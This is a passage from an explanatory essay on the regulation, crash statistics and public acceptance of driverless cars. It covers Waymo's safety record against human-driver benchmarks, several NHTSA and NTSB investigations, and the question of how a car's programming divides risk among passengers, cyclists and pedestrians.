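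Britain uses nearly the same comparison. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must publish a Statement of Safety Principles, which officials will use when deciding which vehicles may drive themselves. The principles must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for safer roads overall. The act is binding, but it has no rule about whom a car should protect in an unavoidable crash. Ministers must consult organisations that represent road users, which gives cyclists and pedestrians a clearer route into the process than the German commission offered. The government asked for evidence on the principles in 2025 and planned to have the whole act in force in the second half of 2027.

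The United States has no federal rule on unavoidable crashes either. Federal guidance for manufacturers included a section on ethical considerations in 2016, but the 2017 version dropped it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the safety regulator, has since concentrated on equipment and crash data. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes a review of how 81 federal safety standards apply to new designs, such as cars with automated driving. NHTSA (2026) also asked the public about the draft UN regulation, to form the American position and consider possible domestic rules. The United States supported the final text, but this does not by itself change what American manufacturers must do.

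American states decide whether driverless cars may use their roads, and on what terms. California requires manufacturers to have permits, and from July 2026 state law lets police send a manufacturer a notice when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic rule. This law gives manufacturers a reason to make their cars follow traffic rules, but it doesn't specify how a car should choose between victims.

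In 2025, China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued advisory ethical guidance for developers of automated driving that puts human safety first. China is also writing binding rules. According to UNECE, China's representative told the UN working group in January 2026 that these rules build on the draft global regulation, with additional and more detailed provisions.

### Who fills the gaps?

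Under all of these texts, safety comes first and a self-driving car should do at least as well as some human driver. German and European law both forbid cars to rank people by personal features. None of the binding texts sets a maximum risk that a car may impose on one person or gives a value for *k*, the extra weight on a death the car causes.

Ordinary traffic law provides some of the missing detail. Since 2020, drivers in Germany have had to leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres when overtaking in towns and 2 metres elsewhere, and self-driving cars have to follow the same rule. Suppose a town lane is 3.5 metres wide, the cyclist takes up the outer metre and the car is 2 metres wide. The cyclist, the legal gap and the car together need 4.5 metres, so the car has to cross the centreline by a metre. German law therefore rules out the close pass, one of the three options the car had behind the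 cyclist at the start. It doesn't specify how far away an oncoming van must be before the wide pass is safe enough, or how many seconds of delay would justify a slightly greater risk.

Leaving such questions open can be a sensible way to handle disagreement. People can accept the same rule without agreeing on the reasons for it, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement. A Kantian can support the ban on personal features because all people have equal dignity, and a utilitarian can support it because cars that rank people would cause fear and resentment. A law that specified *k* would force them to argue about the point on which they differ. It might also fix a number before anyone had much experience with the cars.

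This defence works fairly well for unavoidable crashes. A car that brakes hard in its lane and swerves only into empty space probably complies with every law and guideline described above. Such a car would sometimes kill five people where it could have killed one, which many survey respondents would reject. But because these crashes are rare, lawmakers can leave that disagreement unresolved for some years without much effect on most people's risk.

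The defence is weaker for ordinary driving, because if the law doesn't set the acceptable risk, somebody else does. The manufacturer defines the criteria for judging the remaining risk under the European regulation, taking into account accident data, the performance of careful drivers and the state of the technology. Under the UN guidance, the manufacturer also explains what it means by a careful driver. An authority reviews this work, which limits the manufacturer's choices, but cyclists can't see the criteria or object to them unless somebody publishes them. If nobody does, the law leaves a company and an official to settle the disagreement in private.

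As a remedy, the Ethics Commission's rule 12 called for guidance on programming the cars to be made as transparent as possible and reviewed by an independent body. This rule received far less attention than the dilemmas. European manufacturers already have to include their acceptance criteria in the documents they submit for approval. Publishing these criteria, with separate risk figures for passengers, cyclists and pedestrians, would let people challenge how risk is distributed without first agreeing on a moral theory.

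Regulators would also need the right data. The Road Traffic Act requires owners of self-driving cars to store the car's position, speed and acceleration when it crashes, nearly crashes or swerves unexpectedly. The licensing authority can give anonymous data to universities for accident research. The act's list of data doesn't include the car's distance from other people, so researchers could use the data to find out how fast a car was going when it passed a cyclist, but not how much room it left.

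## What have cars without drivers shown about real dilemmas and public acceptance?

Researchers can now count how often driverless cars are involved in injuries, at least for Waymo, which publishes the distance its robotaxis cover with nobody at the wheel. Its competitors publish little or nothing. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million such miles by the end of March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers in the same areas. The company's safety page now covers 271.3 million miles to the end of June and reports a 95% reduction, or about three such crashes compared with the 58 expected from human drivers over the same distance.

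The table covers crashes in which anyone reported an injury, whoever was at fault.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |

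The method comes from peer-reviewed work by Waymo's researchers. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied it to 56.7 million miles and also found that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at junctions.

Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and other drivers seem to cause most of them. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the mix of crashes for all American driverless-car operators with that for human drivers. In the more severe rear-end crashes, other vehicles ran into driverless cars about eight times as often as driverless cars ran into them.

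### Which human drivers?

Waymo's benchmark uses police records from the counties where its cars operate. It leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the areas where the cars drive most. It also includes the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

These choices have a large effect. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently compared driverless cars with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. They read companies' descriptions of crashes up to the end of 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers. But the study's rate for human drivers in San Francisco was 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 6.71 in Waymo's benchmark.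 The study's rate covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, and doesn't correct for unreported crashes.

Teoh and colleagues counted three Waymo crashes with cyclists, compared with about 2.5 expected at human drivers' crash rate. With so few cases, Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from 62% lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high. They counted one crash with a pedestrian, compared with about four expected at the human rate, which is also inconclusive.

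At these lower rates, human drivers would have had about 23 crashes with pedestrians and 14 with cyclists over the 271.3 million miles in Waymo's longer record. Waymo's seven pedestrian crashes would still be a large reduction, but the difference between its nine cyclist crashes and the expected 14 could be due to chance. This rough comparison probably understates Waymo's advantage, because its cars drive in dense areas where more people walk and cycle. Still, the evidence of a benefit is stronger for pedestrians than for cyclists.

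The cyclist figures are also worth watching because Teoh and colleagues judged that the automated car was, or may have been, the main contributor to three out of five crashes with cyclists, compared with 14% of all reportable crashes across all companies.

Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside. Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that injure someone. Waymo replies that airbags deploy even in empty cars, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by 82% too.

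These rates are all per mile. A robotaxi with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers still has 18% as many, so a ride that replaces a bus trip adds a little danger. The service lowers the total number of injury crashes only if more than 18% of its miles replace miles that people would have driven.

We also can't infer much about the car's ethics policy from the lower rate. In an interview for Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Teoh pointed out that the cars don't get distracted or drunk and, as far as the researchers know, don't speed. Two fleets could both have a much better record than human drivers for these reasons alone, even if they weighed passengers against cyclists quite differently.

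### Has a robotaxi met a trolley case?

Engineers have long said that the trolley choice doesn't come up. Andrew Chatham, an engineer on Google's self-driving project, told the Guardian in 2016 that its cars had never had to choose between two victims. He thought that such a situation would usually mean the car had made a mistake a few seconds earlier, and that the answer was almost always to brake hard.

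The recent crash reports closest to a trolley case fit his description fairly well. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report to NHTSA, the American safety regulator, on a collision in Los Angeles in September 2026. An SUV sped through a junction and came at the Waymo against the direction of traffic. The Waymo slowed, and the SUV hit it head-on and pushed it back into a streetlight. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries.

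This resembles the truck case that Nyholm and Smids imagined, but the report doesn't mention a swerve or anybody on the pavement, so it doesn't establish whether the car faced a dilemma. If the car could have swerved away and the pavement was empty, there was no dilemma, and the only question is whether the car reacted well enough. If people were standing there, the car's braking protected them at its passengers' expense.

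In other cases, the Waymo had no choice to make. The Machine Record also reports that in Miami Beach in July 2026, a driver making a U-turn hit a cyclist and knocked the bicycle into a Waymo that had already stopped. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) gives Waymo's account of a crash in Los Angeles the same month, in which a car hit a pedestrian pushing a cart, then swerved into the opposite lane and struck a Waymo.

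These reports are weak evidence that trolley cases never happen, because nobody wrote them to answer that question. They describe movements and damage, and needn't mention an option that the car's software rejected. The written descriptions can even leave out basic facts. Jang found that in at least 20 of the 112 crashes where the form recorded an airbag deployment, the company's description didn't mention it. Teoh and colleagues read hundreds of these descriptions and classified the type of crash and who contributed to it, but not whether the car could have hit somebody else instead.

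Even if a perfect search found no trolley cases in 271 million driverless miles, the true rate could still be as high as one in about 90 million miles, at the usual 95% confidence level. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so if driverless cars drove all of them, there could be up to 35,000 cases a year. The real number is probably far lower, but we can't establish that from the record so far.

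Some crashes are also unavoidable for a car that has made no mistake. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the collision, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The remaining 18% did not necessarily involve a choice between victims, but such a choice could arise in crashes of this kind.

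Finally, designers can settle such a choice, for instance by having the car always brake, even if no car ever faces it. Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz, told Car and Driver in 2016 that a car should save its occupants if they were the only people it could be sure of saving. The company then denied that its cars would favour occupants. Both statements were about policy for cars that were not yet on the road.

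### What investigators and cities have questioned

The incidents that drew official attention in 2025 and 2026 mostly involved ordinary driving decisions. On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious US transport accidents, she got out of a car in a queue and ran across the road in front of it, past a stopped SUV. The preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) put the Waymo's speed at 17 mph. The limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 12 metres earlier. The car braked and hit her at less than 6 mph, according to McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026). She had minor injuries.

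If the car had been going 2 mph slower, at 15 mph, and had started braking at the same point, it would have stopped just short of her, assuming steady braking. The distance a car then needs is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 17² − 6² = 253 units of distance, while stopping from 15 mph takes 15² = 225.

So the important decision came before the girl appeared. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles around. The car was driving well under the speed limit, but that doesn't settle whether it was cautious enough. Designers have to decide how much a car should slow down for people it can't see, as at the crossing hidden by a parked van.

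American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Waymos in Austin, Texas, kept illegally passing school buses despite several attempts to correct the problem, according to School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student*. The law already protects the children, so the cars' failure to follow it posed no moral dilemma, but a fault in shared software can repeat across a whole fleet.

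Waymo's driverless cars got stuck in San Francisco in December 2025, after a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses and put out many of the traffic lights. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) explains that the cars treated dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation before going on. The requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and cars sat at junctions with their hazard lights flashing. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* adds that the cars blocked streets and that Waymo had to suspend its service for a time.

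Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who writes about trust in autonomous systems, stresses that no Waymo crashed, nobody got hurt, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out. But a car that stops when in doubt can also hurt people by holding up an ambulance, and crash figures wouldn't include that harm. A cost function that treats a stationary car as harmless also omits the effects on everyone stuck behind it.

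### How safe do people want the cars to be?

Many people want self-driving cars to be much safer than the average driver. In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, who also ran the early surveys on self-sacrificing cars, reported three studies with more than 4,500 people. They attributed this demand partly to distrust of algorithms and partly to most drivers' belief that they are better than average. People who think they drive unusually well have little reason to switch to a car that is only slightly safer than the average driver.

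Slotkin makes the same argument with the newer crash data and thinks this double standard leads to more deaths by delaying safer cars. The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety offices, agrees. Its chief executive, Jonathan Adkins, complained in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human* that people expect the cars "to be flawless" while accepting deaths from human driving.

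High safety demands aren't always a sign of bias, though. Most drivers really can be safer than average, because a small share of dangerous driving raises the average crash rate. Suppose drunk, tired or distracted driving makes up 10% of miles and causes half of all crashes. The crash rate for the other 90% of miles is then only 56% of the average. A car that is 30% safer than average would crash more often over the same distance than someone who always drives sober and alert.

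The same car would clearly benefit pedestrians, who can't choose which drivers they meet. They face drunk drivers as well as sober ones, so the average is the right comparison for them. How much safety it is sensible to demand therefore depends on whether you are thinking about your own ride or the traffic around you. With these numbers, Waymo's reductions of around 80% would satisfy both riders and pedestrians, at least on the kinds of road it has data for.

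Public trust has lagged behind the cars' crash record. In an early 2025 survey by AAA, the American motoring association, only 13% of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving car to drive them, up from 9% a year earlier. About six in ten were afraid to ride in one. The survey was nationwide, and many respondents had probably never seen a robotaxi.

Driverless taxi service has kept growing where it is available. Waymo's cars covered about 50 million driverless miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, about as many as in the whole IIHS study, which ran from 2021 to 2024. The cars carried no passengers for some of those miles, but the growth suggests that plenty of people accept them. Some people who say they are afraid may ride anyway once their friends have, or the riders may be the minority who never minded.

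### What a single crash does to trust

Two crashes damaged public confidence in ways that years of statistics could not easily repair. In 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian. In 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues hold that these crashes were enough to reduce confidence and shut down both programmes. But Cruise had failed to report its crash fully to NHTSA, so some of the reaction may have been to the company's conduct.

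A more recent case comes from London, where Waymo was competing to launch robotaxis against the British firm Wayve, Uber's partner (Digital Journal, *Race for robotaxi market arrives in London*, 2026). On 27 June 2026, a Waymo on the Old Kent Road left a queue of traffic to turn right into a side street and collided with an oncoming motorbike. *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into...* (O'Malley, 2026) recounts how a photograph spread on the social network Bluesky, where many people took it as conclusive proof that autonomous vehicles are dangerous and don't belong on British streets.

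A photograph taken after a collision can't show who was at fault, whether software or a person was driving, or how often such collisions happen. In America, Waymo has had eight injury crashes involving motorcyclists, compared with the 43 expected from its benchmark, which is some evidence against the commenters. But Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo hasn't yet launched, and London's streets differ a lot from those of Phoenix. People who reply to a post about a crash also aren't a fair sample of Londoners.

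Adkins, quoted by Smart Cities Dive, wants people to judge the technology by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video". That is right for estimating how dangerous the cars are overall, but less convincing when one incident exposes a fault that every car shares. Unlike a video of a human driver passing a school bus, a video of a Waymo doing so can show how thousands of other cars will behave. The later incidents in Austin showed that people who reacted strongly to the first such video had a point.

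The turn in London crossed oncoming traffic, which is the manoeuvre Himmelreich asked about. Even if Waymo's cars turn more safely than human drivers, a motorcyclist could object that the cars should wait for a longer gap or take another route. Comparisons with human drivers can't resolve this objection, because they don't show how many people a more cautious policy would have spared or how much delay it would have caused.

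The data published now aren't enough to check how fairly a fleet distributes risk. Waymo publishes its miles, crashes and locations, but not the gaps its cars accept when turning or the room they leave cyclists. The federal reports give only the worst injury in each crash, so researchers can't use them to work out how the remaining harm is divided between passengers and people outside the vehicle.

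Passenger numbers can't fill this gap either. People who dislike a robotaxi's driving can order a different ride, but the motorcyclist on the Old Kent Road could not opt out. Polls of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists in Phoenix or San Francisco, who have shared their streets with these cars for years, would measure social acceptability better than ride counts or a national survey of drivers.
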